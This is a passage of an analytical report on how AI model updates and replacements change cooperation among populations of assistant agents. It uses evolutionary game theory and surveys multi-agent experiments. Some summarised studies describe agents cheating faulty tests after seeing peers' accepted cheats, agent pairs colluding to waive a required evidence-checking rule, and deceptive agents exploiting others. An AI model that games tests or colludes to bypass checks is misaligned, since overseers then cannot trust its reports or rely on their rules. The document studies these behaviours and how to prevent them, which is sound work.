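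Most of these evolutionary models draw each mutant independently from a fixed list of strategies. New AI models, however, come from a few developers, resemble earlier versions in some ways, and reach many agents at once. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than it does in evolutionary models with random mutations.

The mutation equation for groups of three gives the size of this effect. The next table uses T = 1.2 and μ = 0.2, a mutation rate close to the booking service's. Starting from the stable mixture of s₁ and defectors, it compares mutants that adopt any of the four strategies at random with mutants that all become defectors.

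| P | Average payoff, stability analysis | Random mutants | All mutants defect | Highest μ at which s₁ survives if all mutants defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.001 |

Random mutation raises the average payoff at all three values of P, especially where the stability analysis predicts almost no cooperation. Three of the four strategies cooperate when everyone else does, and a random mutant usually has one of these strategies. If all mutants defect, the same mutation rate removes most cooperation at P = 0.2 and all of it at the other two values. If every mutant instead adopted s₂, everyone would eventually cooperate and earn 1. Knowing that 22 assistants change each week therefore does little to help predict cooperation unless one also knows which strategies they adopt.

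When mutations are this frequent, the population at least reaches its long-run behavior sooner. With μ at 0.2, 1/(δμ) is only 50 generations, or about a year if each generation lasts a week. A forecast for the booking service could then be tested within a few years, if the mix of new versions stayed the same for that long.

The distribution of mutants matters in two-player games too. Nowak favours mutants with clear-cut rules, meaning they almost always or almost never cooperate after a given outcome. When he drew the cooperation probabilities evenly between zero and one, many games no longer reached their maximum payoff. Drawing only clear-cut rules worked for players who remember two rounds but not for those who remember one. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) reports considerably more cooperation in some games when mutants have more extreme rules,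 especially if players rarely make mistakes.

It is unclear which of these distributions resembles new AI models. A model that follows instructions strictly may have clear-cut rules, but Affonso's game results included many intermediate cooperation rates. Developers could measure the distribution with the scripted-partner tests described earlier, by recording how often each new version cooperates after each outcome.

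New versions may also change only part of their predecessor's strategy. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, examined eight strategies, each made up of a first move, a response to cooperation, and a response to defection. Cooperation was substantially lower when a mutant could differ from its parent in only one of these parts than when it could have any other strategy. Under this restriction, always-defect could not turn into tit-for-tat in a single step. The simulations used low mutation rates, so they don't show how much cooperation would fall on a service like the booking example. But if new model versions usually keep most of their predecessor's strategy, a population of defectors could take longer to produce the reciprocators it needs for cooperation.

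When selection is weak, even a small mutation bias can determine which strategy is most common. García and Traulsen show that, for any finite strength of selection, a sufficiently large difference between mutation rates in the two directions can outweigh any disadvantage in the game. If successive updates to a widely used model line kept reducing cooperation, as two did in the GPT Mini line, they could keep a selfish strategy common even though the agents using it earned less.

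A moderate bias in which strategies mutants adopt need not remove the benefit of variety. Tkadlec and colleagues found that cooperation still peaked at intermediate mutation rates when half of all mutants were defectors. Cycles can also occur without evenly distributed mutants, as Toupo and colleagues showed with one-way mutations. However, the distribution of mutants affects how much cooperation occurs and which mutation rates support it, so neither the 90 per cent in the three-strategy model nor Nowak's limits of 0.005 and 0.05 can be applied directly to AI agents.

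Independence also matters because the two-player results need a steady supply of varied mutants, including the few defectors that limit the number of unconditional cooperators. The 360 assistants on a shared alias produce no mutants between updates, and each update adds perhaps one new strategy across all of them. A thousand assistants that run on a handful of models and prompts may therefore behave more like Nowak's population of 100, in which mutation shortens periods of cooperation, than like his population of 1,000.

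In the models of Nowak and of Tkadlec and colleagues, a mutant can adopt any strategy, including one that has died out. Defectors never take over permanently in these models because mutation eventually reintroduces reciprocators. A retired AI model can return only if someone has kept its weights. If the remaining versions all flood the booking service whenever others do, and none ever holds back first, releasing more similar models may not restore cooperation, however frequent the releases are.

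## Predicting the effect of changing many agents at once

The effect of new versions also depends on how many assistants change on the same day. If the alias shared by 360 of the 1,000 booking assistants moves to a model that floods, more than a third of the population changes strategy at once. A proof of evolutionary stability doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to invasions that start small.

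### The invasion barrier and several mutants at once

Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju (2012), in *Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations*, define evolutionary stability in terms of the size of an invasion. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival μ, there is some share ε̄ above zero such that

π(σ | εμ + (1 − ε)σ) > π(μ | εμ + (1 − ε)σ) whenever 0 < ε ≤ ε̄.

Here ε is the share of the population that has switched to the rival. The invasion barrier is the largest ε̄ that satisfies the definition, and it can differ between rivals. It can be any positive value, however small.

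An update can also introduce several new strategies at once, because a new model may behave differently under different prompts. For this case, Ghatak and colleagues require the resident strategy to earn more than each mutant while all the mutants are rare. Some evolutionarily stable strategies fail this test. In their example, two players each lose 1 if they choose the same action and nothing if they choose differently, much like assistants choosing between two identical servers. The only evolutionarily stable strategy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. Newcomers who choose the first server 75 per cent of the time crowd it and so earn less than the residents. But if equally many newcomers favour the second server just as strongly, the load stays even, everyone loses 0.5 on average, and selection removes neither group of newcomers.

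Ghatak and colleagues prove that a strategy that is stable against two simultaneous mutants is stable against any number of them. They also prove that only a pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, can have this property. A randomising strategy earns an average of what its component strategies would earn, so if all the components arrive together as mutants, at least one of them does at least as well as the randomising strategy.

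These proofs cover two-player games. *Evolutionarily Stable Preferences Against Multiple Mutations in Multi-player Games* (2018) studies the same problem in larger groups, with players who inherit preferences instead of fixed rules. In one of its examples, a mixed set of mutants invades a stable population. Mutants in the paper are still so rare that groups containing several of them barely affect the results, but after an update to a quarter of all agents, a group of twenty would contain five changed members on average.

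Large updates that would be harmless separately can also let defectors spread when combined. In a population of tit-for-tat players in the two-player, ten-round game from the start, an update that turns 60 per cent of them into unconditional cooperators would not let a rare defector spread. Nor would defectors spread after an update that turns 25 per cent of the players into defectors. But if both updates arrive on the same day, defectors earn 8.15, tit-for-tat players 7.95 and unconditional cooperators 7.5. Defectors then spread until the unconditional cooperators they exploit are scarce.

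### How the barrier shrinks in larger groups

In this example, each cooperative assistant cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating only while everyone else in its group does. All other assistants always defect. Games last ten rounds on average, groups form at random, and T = 1.2 and P = 0.2 as before. If x is the share of cooperators, a player's n − 1 partners are all cooperators with probability xⁿ⁻¹.

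- If all the partners are cooperators, a cooperator earns 10. A defector earns 1.2 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other nine, or 3 in total. Cooperating is worth 7 more.
- If any partner is a defector, everyone defects from the second round on, whatever the player does. Only the first round differs, and there a cooperator earns 0.2 less. With these payoffs the loss is the same however many partners defect.

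Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if

7xⁿ⁻¹ > 0.2(1 − xⁿ⁻¹), or xⁿ⁻¹ > 0.2/7.2 ≈ 0.028.

The next table solves this for x. The barrier protecting cooperation is whatever remains above the required share.

| Group size | Cooperators needed | Barrier protecting cooperation | If 25% of cooperators start defecting | If 25% of defectors start cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 97% | Cooperation recovers | Cooperation spreads |
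| 4 | 30% | 70% | Cooperation recovers | Defection persists |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | Cooperation recovers | Defection persists |
| 20 | 83% | 17% | Cooperation dies out | Defection persists |

In every row, a single defector earns less than the cooperators, so a test with one mutant would show no difference between groups of two and groups of twenty. An update to a quarter of the agents destroys cooperation in groups of 14 or more. If all 360 assistants on the shared alias started flooding, that would destroy cooperation in groups of ten too.

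Eriksson and Lindgren point out that large groups need very long games to resist defectors. In groups of twenty, games would have to last about 60 rounds for cooperation to withstand the 25 per cent update. Even with 1,000 rounds, the barrier would be only 35 per cent.

A population that stays within its barrier can still lose most of its earnings. After the 25 per cent update, only 6 per cent of groups of ten have no defector, and average earnings drop from 10 to 3. Under the selection equation, the defectors' share takes about 35 generations to halve.

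### Rolling out an update in steps

Developers can release a new version to a few users at a time. Suppose the 25 per cent update reaches groups of twenty in five steps, each turning another 5 per cent of the population from cooperators into defectors. The barrier is 17.2 per cent.

| Rollout | Defectors just after the last step | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 25% | Cooperation dies out |
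| Five steps, no time to recover | 25% | Cooperation dies out |
| Five steps, 10 generations apart | 17.6% | Cooperation dies out |
| Five steps, 20 generations apart | 8.6% | Cooperation recovers |

Selection never restores more than about 0.24 percentage points per generation here, so it needs about 20 generations to make up for a 5-point step. If each generation lasts a week, spacing the five steps that far apart would take 80 weeks, longer than any of the retired models described earlier stayed available. A rollout over a few days leaves no time for selection to act, so it is equivalent to a single large update.

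Short steps are still useful because they give people a chance to stop. After the first step, only 36 per cent of groups of twenty have no defector, and average earnings have fallen from 10 to 5.3, a drop that the operator of a service would almost certainly notice. Cooperation could still recover after the third step, when 15 per cent of agents have changed, but not after the fourth.

A developer who has passed the barrier still has some time to restore cooperation. Cooperation almost stops on the day of a 25 per cent update, but cooperators take about 140 generations to fall from 75 to 50 per cent of the population. If the developer restores the old version for a third of the changed agents soon after the update, the population is back on the cooperative side of the barrier, provided the unchanged agents have kept their strategy.

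### When an update starts cooperation

By the same arithmetic, a shared update can also establish cooperation in a population of defectors. A single conditional cooperator cannot spread there, but an update can create enough of them at once. An update to 25 per cent of agents is enough in groups of two or three, and updating the 360 assistants on the alias would be enough in groups of four. In groups of twenty, the update would have to reach 83 per cent of agents.

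An update of this kind can fail if it is released in stages. Suppose that cooperation in groups of four needs a 30 per cent share to spread, and that the 36 per cent arrive in four steps of 9 points each. With ten generations between steps, selection removes some of the early cooperators, but the share of cooperators still reaches 33 per cent. With thirty generations between steps, it reaches only 28 per cent, and the population returns to defection. A developer who expects an update to improve cooperation should therefore release it quickly, even though a slow release helps protect a population from a harmful update.

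Which agents change also matters, because cooperators do better when they are clustered together. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (Schonmann and Boyd, 2016) finds that the amount of clustering rare cooperators need depends on their strategy. Players who keep cooperating when a small fraction of the group cooperates need only modest clustering, but players who demand nearly universal cooperation, like the agents in the example above, need a lot.

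A developer probably can't choose which assistants meet on an open booking service, but if it could update whole groups at a time, the requirement would be easy to meet. A cooperator earns 10 in a fully cooperative group and 1.8 among defectors, who earn 2 from each other. Rare cooperators therefore do better than defectors once about 2.4 per cent of their games are with cooperators only, whatever the group size. Updating by group would also limit the damage from a harmful version, because its agents would earn 2 in their own groups while everyone else still earned 10.

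### Experiments on small groups of changed agents

We have assumed so far that unchanged agents keep their strategies until users replace them, and stop cooperating as soon as anyone in the group defects. Language models may change their strategies before they are replaced, and may keep cooperating after someone defects.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested groups of four agents in which one had different instructions from the other three. All ran on Gemma 3 12B. In each of 30 rounds, an agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste that reduced everyone's harvest. When the agents could send messages, one agent instructed to deceive earned 7.13 per round among three benevolent agents, who earned 1.38 each. The benevolent agents kept cleaning and had no way to exclude it. If users chose agents by these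 earnings, deceptive agents could probably spread from a single copy, so the barrier would be close to zero. One benevolent agent among three deceivers earned 0.79, while each deceiver earned 3.32. The instructions never changed during a game, so the experiment measures which agents would gain by invading first, but not whether others would follow.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied whether the other agents follow when some change their behavior. In each round of its game, two randomly chosen agents each name a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last few games and isn't told that it belongs to a population. Populations of 24 agents usually agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

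Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a convention holds by starting with populations whose members remembered only one letter, then introducing committed agents who always named the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 70B, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent with Llama 2 70B. The share also depended on the letter, since agents running each model reached one convention more often and gave it up less easily. Llama 3.1 70B agents abandoned their weaker convention even without committed agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

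A model update differs from this experiment. Matching letters benefits both players, whereas a defector gains at the others' expense. The committed agents also ignored their partners' behavior, but updated assistants would normally respond to the assistants around them and might return to the old convention. The unchanged agents switched because of what they remembered, within at most a few dozen rounds and without any selection by users. An update could therefore change a convention far sooner than the settling times suggest.

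Results from 24 agents may not carry over to a large service. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that population size affects such games in a non-linear way that varies between models. Above a critical size, the simulations match deterministic predictions of which convention each starting population will reach. An operator could use such predictions to estimate the barrier for a large population.

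Reversing an update may not undo its effects if other agents have followed it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed an agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two opinions it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion almost always fitted

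½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where m runs from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The strength of conformity is β, and h is the model's own leaning. If β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough, a population can remain in agreement on the opinion that its members would not otherwise favour. This was true of more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 Mini.

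De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed their opinion to a population of 50, and later removed them. On one question, 35 such agents converted the population to their opinion, and it kept that opinion after they were removed, but on another question even 225 had no lasting effect. The agents only stated opinions and had nothing to gain or lose. If assistants conform in a similar way when they decide whether to flood, restoring the old version on the updated assistants might leave all the others flooding.

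*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that cheating can also spread this way. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so they could pass every test only by using a forbidden trick. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. Most of Vaid's 17 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

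Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3 per cent of the 191 agents that weren't planted, so most of the first 11 per cent cheated without having seen its work. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, so the faulty test probably set off some of the cheating.

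In these experiments, the models stayed the same and agents changed their behaviour because of what they saw. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. A model update would change some agents directly, and they would stay changed in later tasks. Its total effect could include both the updated agents and those that copy them.

By a rough calculation, copying could let a small update break cooperation. Suppose booking assistants interact in groups of ten, where the barrier is 33 per cent, and an update makes 10 per cent of them flood. If unchanged assistants copied flooding at the rates in Vaid's networks, and kept it up in later games, 35 per cent of the population would be flooding after one round of copying. That would break cooperation, even though the update itself changed less than a third of the agents needed to do so directly. The rates come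 from programming tasks and may be quite different on a booking service. If the unchanged assistants resisted copying as Claude Opus 5.5 did, the share would stay at 10 per cent and cooperation would recover.

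## Carrying cooperation through a replacement

Cooperation can survive an update if whatever produces it lies outside the part being updated. For example, a booking assistant might avoid flooding the service with requests because its prompt tells it to, or because the service charges for flooding. A new model would get the same instruction or face the same charge, so it may also hold back.

### Where the behaviour resides

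*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) distinguishes a deployed agent from the model that runs it. Developers can replace the model while the agent keeps its commitments, editable memory, and procedures. Cooperation can also depend on things outside the agent: records that others can read and the rules of the interaction.

| What holds the behaviour | Example on the booking service | Changes that erase it |
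|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model holds back without being told | New model version, fine-tuning |
| Prompt | An instruction to limit requests | Prompt edit |
| The agent's memory | Notes that other assistants held back | Clearing or shortening the memory |
| Public records | A count of floods for each account | New account, reset of the records |
| Rules of the interaction | A charge for each flood | The operator changes the rules |

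Replacing a model directly erases only what was in its weights. The prompt, notes and records can remain, but cooperation that depends on them continues only if the new model reads them and responds as the old one did, which is never certain.

Some systems store a norm where every agent will see it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose norms and vote on them, and the system shows the winning norm to all agents in later rounds. A newcomer can read the norm on arrival, so it doesn't depend on any one agent's memory. Whether the norm benefits the group still depends partly on the model and the prompt.

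### Replacing one partner in an established pair

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether a joint habit outlasts the agents that formed it. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work. A rule allowed them to approve it only on complete evidence, but the channel between them was always too small to carry all the evidence. They earned points for correct verdicts, so approving work from a summary usually raised their score. With this reward, both agents in many pairs soon waived the rule, which never happened in new pairs without it.

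Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had waived the rule twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The experiment used three models, 45 saved histories and 1,325 runs. Cahyono replaced an agent by clearing its memory while keeping the same model. The table gives the percentage of the next five episodes in which both agents waived the rule.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
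|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues, neither replaced | 78 | 100 | 97 |
| Reward continues, one replaced | 33 | 79 | 49 |
| Reward continues, both replaced | 12 | 79 | 16 |
| Reward stops, neither replaced | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, one replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward stops, both replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents kept the habit after the reward that had produced it ended. Even when they were notified that the reward had ended, both agents waived the rule in 56, 100 and 97 per cent of episodes.

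Replacing one agent after the reward stopped ended the joint habit, because the newcomer never approved without full evidence. The remaining agent still did so in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents did so less often beside a newcomer than beside their old partner, so the newcomer's stricter behaviour had some influence.

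While the reward continued, the agents often returned to waiving the rule, and in two of the three models they did so faster when one of the original agents remained. Both agents waived the rule at least twice within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one agent replaced, compared with 2 of 15 with both replaced. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs re-formed the habit in every run, whether one or both agents were replaced.

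When the newcomer ran on a different model from the old agent, the habit still returned in 69 of 90 runs across the six combinations of models. Pairs of new agents with the same mix of models formed the habit in 38 of 90 runs. All these runs kept the reward, so they don't show how a different model would behave without it.

Cahyono also deleted parts of both agents' memory when the reward stopped. The percentages again measure how often both agents waived the rule.

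| Deleted from memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Private reflections | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Messages between the agents | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The habit survived in eight of the nine cases where only one part was missing. In a small pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents could remember only their last five episodes. Their joint waiving fell to 24 per cent over the first five episodes after the reward stopped and to zero over the next five, while agents with full memories stayed at 72 per cent. A service that automatically shortens an agent's memory could therefore gradually erase a habit even if no one replaces the agent.

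No run tested the most important case for a model update, in which the new model receives the old one's notes. A developer who upgrades an assistant may pass these on, but every replacement in the runs started with an empty memory. Since the habit persisted through memory in all three models, a new model with the notes might well continue it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* doesn't follow an agent through a live migration either.

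Restraint may also be harder to preserve than this habit. Approving usually earned the approving agent points, so neither agent gave anything up. An assistant that holds back on the booking service gives up 0.2 each time, so it may need more than a memory of past cooperation to keep holding back.

### Preserving cooperation also preserves collusion

If memory carries restraint through an update, it will carry harmful agreements too. Assistants that have learned to keep other users out of a service may have habits as stable as those of assistants that have learned to share it fairly. The two cases differ in how they affect people outside the group, which a measure of cooperation among the agents doesn't capture. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde recommends that evaluations also measure who benefits and who is made worse off.

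A developer therefore needs to inspect a memory before transferring it. Deleting the suspicious parts may not be enough, because the habit often survived partial deletion. A complete reset ended the habit in all three models but would presumably also erase useful cooperation that depends on memory.

Removing the cause was more selective. When Cahyono enlarged the channel so that the full evidence fitted, agents with the established habit approved deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They kept their memories and followed the rule, which they could now satisfy. An operator who finds assistants colluding to get around an unworkable limit could try fixing the limit before wiping anything. The habit also seemed fairly narrow, because in a pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that had been waiving the rule never lied to an auditor to protect their partner.

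### Cooperation that rests on records

Cooperation can work without lasting partners if strangers can check each other's past behavior. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) model this in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, using a very large population with constant turnover. In each period, players pair up at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some players then leave, and an equal number of newcomers arrive with a record of zero.

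A player's record counts its past defections, plus a few cooperative moves that the system wrongly recorded as defections. Two players cooperate if both records are below a limit K, and otherwise both defect. A player whose record reaches K permanently loses its good standing.

Turnover helps here because newcomers keep up the supply of good records. Without it, recording errors would eventually bring nearly all players to the limit, however careful they were. The newcomers here follow the same rule as everyone else, whereas those in the evolutionary models above were mutants.

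For the rule to be in each player's interest, two conditions must hold:

- A player with a clean record must prefer cooperating with a partner in good standing to cheating. Good standing is worth protecting only if enough other players have it too.
- A player one step from the limit must prefer defecting against a partner in bad standing. If almost everyone else were in good standing, it would rather accept the sucker's payoff to protect its record, and the punishment would break down.

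When R = 1, S = 0, players are long-lived and errors are rare, the share of players in good standing must therefore lie between (T − 1)/(1 − P) and P. The next table applies these limits to T = 1.2. Both players must be in good standing to cooperate, so the last column is the square of the upper limit.

| P | Share in good standing must exceed | And must not exceed | Most games with mutual cooperation |
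|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 20% | None |
| 0.3 | 29% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 70% | 49% |

These levels of cooperation are modest, and the rule fails altogether at P = 0.2, the value used most often for the booking service. *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky) proves that other ways of dividing records into good and permanently bad can't raise the upper limit.

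The record treats all defections alike, so a player who defects to punish a cheat looks the same as the cheat. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, show that records which also include the partner's actions can support full cooperation, even at P = 0.2, if players stay long enough and errors are rare. They also find that more elaborate rules can sometimes achieve full cooperation when records contain only a player's own actions, but not at P = 0.2 and T = 1.2.

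Simple records become less effective in larger groups. Suppose everyone contributes only if all members are in good standing, and a lone contributor loses two thirds of what each member would gain from full cooperation. By Clark and colleagues' formula, the extra payoff from cheating must be below 40 per cent of that gain in pairs, 25 per cent in groups of three and 6 per cent in groups of ten. If contributions become less valuable as more people contribute, records of players' own actions support no cooperation.

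Cooperation in the pair model can survive a few newcomers who follow a different rule. In one simulation, 5 per cent of players switched from a limit of five defections to a limit of one. They did better at first because the others trusted their clean records. But they defected more often, soon lost their good standing, and died out. As with evolutionary stability, the proof covers only small groups of such players.

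### What a new version inherits from a record

The effect of a model update depends on what the service attaches records to. If it attaches them to user accounts, a new version inherits its predecessor's standing. A cooperative assistant then keeps its partners' trust after an upgrade, but so does an assistant that has just moved to a model that floods. Suppose the limit is five recorded floods and the 360 assistants on the shared alias all have clean records. If the alias moves to a flooding model, they can flood 1,800 times in total before the last of them loses its good standing. An assistant already in bad standing can't restore its reputation by moving to a better model.

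Attaching records to the model version solves this but creates other problems. A version's record fills up quickly because it combines the behaviour of many assistants, including those whose users gave them unusual prompts. Each release also starts with a blank record, so a developer could escape a bad reputation by releasing a new version.

Online marketplaces face the same problem when users can rejoin under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have built up a record. For AI agents, this would penalise every update, even harmless ones. With a new GPT version about every two months, some assistants might spend much of their time being treated poorly as newcomers.

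Language models may not even follow such a convention. In the reputation games in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If assistants on the booking service behaved the same way, a blank record would be an advantage.

A service could attach records to accounts and note the model version beside each entry. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when the model behind an agent changes, earlier evidence should expire and the agent should be checked again. The account would remain responsible for past floods, but partners wouldn't treat the old version's good conduct as evidence about the new one. This requires a reliable way to tell which model an agent runs on. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), existing work has not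 fully solved how to verifiably link the user, the code and the responsible party.

Someone must also write honest records. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes how eBay sellers gave bad ratings in return to buyers who rated them badly, which discouraged honest ratings. eBay stopped letting sellers do this in 2008. The operator of a booking service can avoid the problem by recording floods itself.

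### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing together.
- **Reputation:** partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's history.
- **Mediation:** agents can let a third party act for them, following a published plan that depends on who else has done the same.
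- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

They prove that all four can support full cooperation among rational players, although the proof for reputation requires histories that also cover former partners. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem does not predict what language models will do.

The experiment tested six model configurations in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Scores run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The second column shows the average score for an equal mix of the six, and the third shows the score after 1,000 steps of the replicator equation. The last column shows what the least successful model would earn as a lone newcomer in the resulting population.

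| Mechanism | Equal mix | After selection | Worst lone newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | – | – |
| Reputation, former partners' histories too | 0.23 | – | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was, but with repetition, mediation or contracts it brought cooperation close to its maximum. The equation has no mutation, so these scores would be reached only after a long period without new versions. The equal mix is a better guide to a service where many assistants have just changed models.

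Cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed every round. This is a bad sign for services that rely on reputation, but Tewolde warns that the experiment compares particular versions of each mechanism. For example, the agents had no shared norm for interpreting each other's histories. Longer histories made the results worse, even though in theory more context should help. Clark and colleagues recommend a simpler record than the longest histories in the experiment, one that covers only a player's own games.

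No one changed an agent's model during a game, so the results can't directly show which mechanisms survive an update, but how each mechanism works gives some indication. Repetition works only if the new model knows what happened before and responds as the old one did. Reputation requires accurate records that still apply to the new version. Mediation and contracts depend less on the model, because the mediator's plan or the agreed payments stay in force whichever model an agent uses.

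With T = 1.2 and P = 0.2, an assistant gains 0.2 by flooding the booking service, whatever the others do. If the service charged the assistant more than 0.2 for each flood, holding back would be its best choice in every round. Cooperation would no longer depend on memory, records or the share of other cooperators. The invasion barrier and the settling time would then matter little, as long as the agents respond to the charge.

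Some models don't respond well. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 under mediation and 0.45 with contracts in the equal mix. Tewolde and colleagues saw it identify the best action but then choose at random to stay unpredictable. The models in Huynh and colleagues' experiment hardly responded to risk either. Fines had mixed results in Cahyono's experiment. With an unexplained fine, joint waiving was 66, 100 and 98 per cent for the three models. Adding a message that named the violation lowered it to 19, 82 and 86 per cent. The fine only cancelled what a correct approval earned, so a larger one might have worked better. An operator should at least tell assistants what a fine is for.

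### Comparing the practical choices

| Measure | Main cost | How it can fail | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer memory | Inspecting the memory and adapting it to the new model | The new model ignores it, or inherits a harmful habit | Behaviour is the same without the memory, or a copy without it refuses what the agent approves |
| Keep records | Logging conduct and verifying identities | Offenders open new accounts, or a new version exploits old trust | Floods come from new accounts, or from trusted accounts just after a release |
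| Enforce contracts | Measuring conduct and collecting payments | Agents ignore the charge, or agree to harm outsiders | Flooding doesn't fall when the charge rises, or outsiders' costs increase |
| Test against the old version | Running games before each update | The test differs from real use | Cooperation changes after a release that passed |
| Delay retirement | Running old models for longer | Old faults persist and many agents later change together | More and more agents share one shutdown date |

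A charge is probably the best first choice for the operator of a booking service, because it works without the cooperation of dozens of developers. But it requires a clear definition of flooding, which may be hard to agree on when some users have good reasons for sending many requests. Records are useful where the operator can observe bad conduct but can't charge for it. They deter established agents more than new ones, because an agent that abandons its identity loses both its score and the long history behind it (*Tempting the Agent*, 2026).

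The developer chooses whether to transfer memory, which takes little work if the agent already keeps its notes outside the model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes running the same model with and without these notes, and comparing the old model with the new one. If the new model holds back only when it has the notes, its restraint depends on them. If it holds back either way, the developer can clear them without losing restraint. The paper also warns against relying on an agent's account of itself, and adds an independent model as judge and a comparison with known correct decisions.

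These runs could be part of the version test described earlier, which would cost about $2,000 for a full set of games. A developer could use the results to decide whether to postpone the update, change the prompt, or release the new version in stages, though testing alone doesn't preserve cooperation.

Delaying retirement would prevent few replacements. Of the 90 weekly model replacements in the booking example, only 6 came from assistants that waited until their model retired, so doubling the lifetime of every model would prevent about 3. If the 360 assistants on the alias pinned their version until retirement, their replacements would fall from 65 a week to 7, and the total from 90 to about 32. Pinning requires little more than editing a model name, but it delays improvements as well as harmful changes. If all 360 pinned the same version, they would also lose it on the same day, so their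 developers would need to switch at different times to avoid another large simultaneous change.
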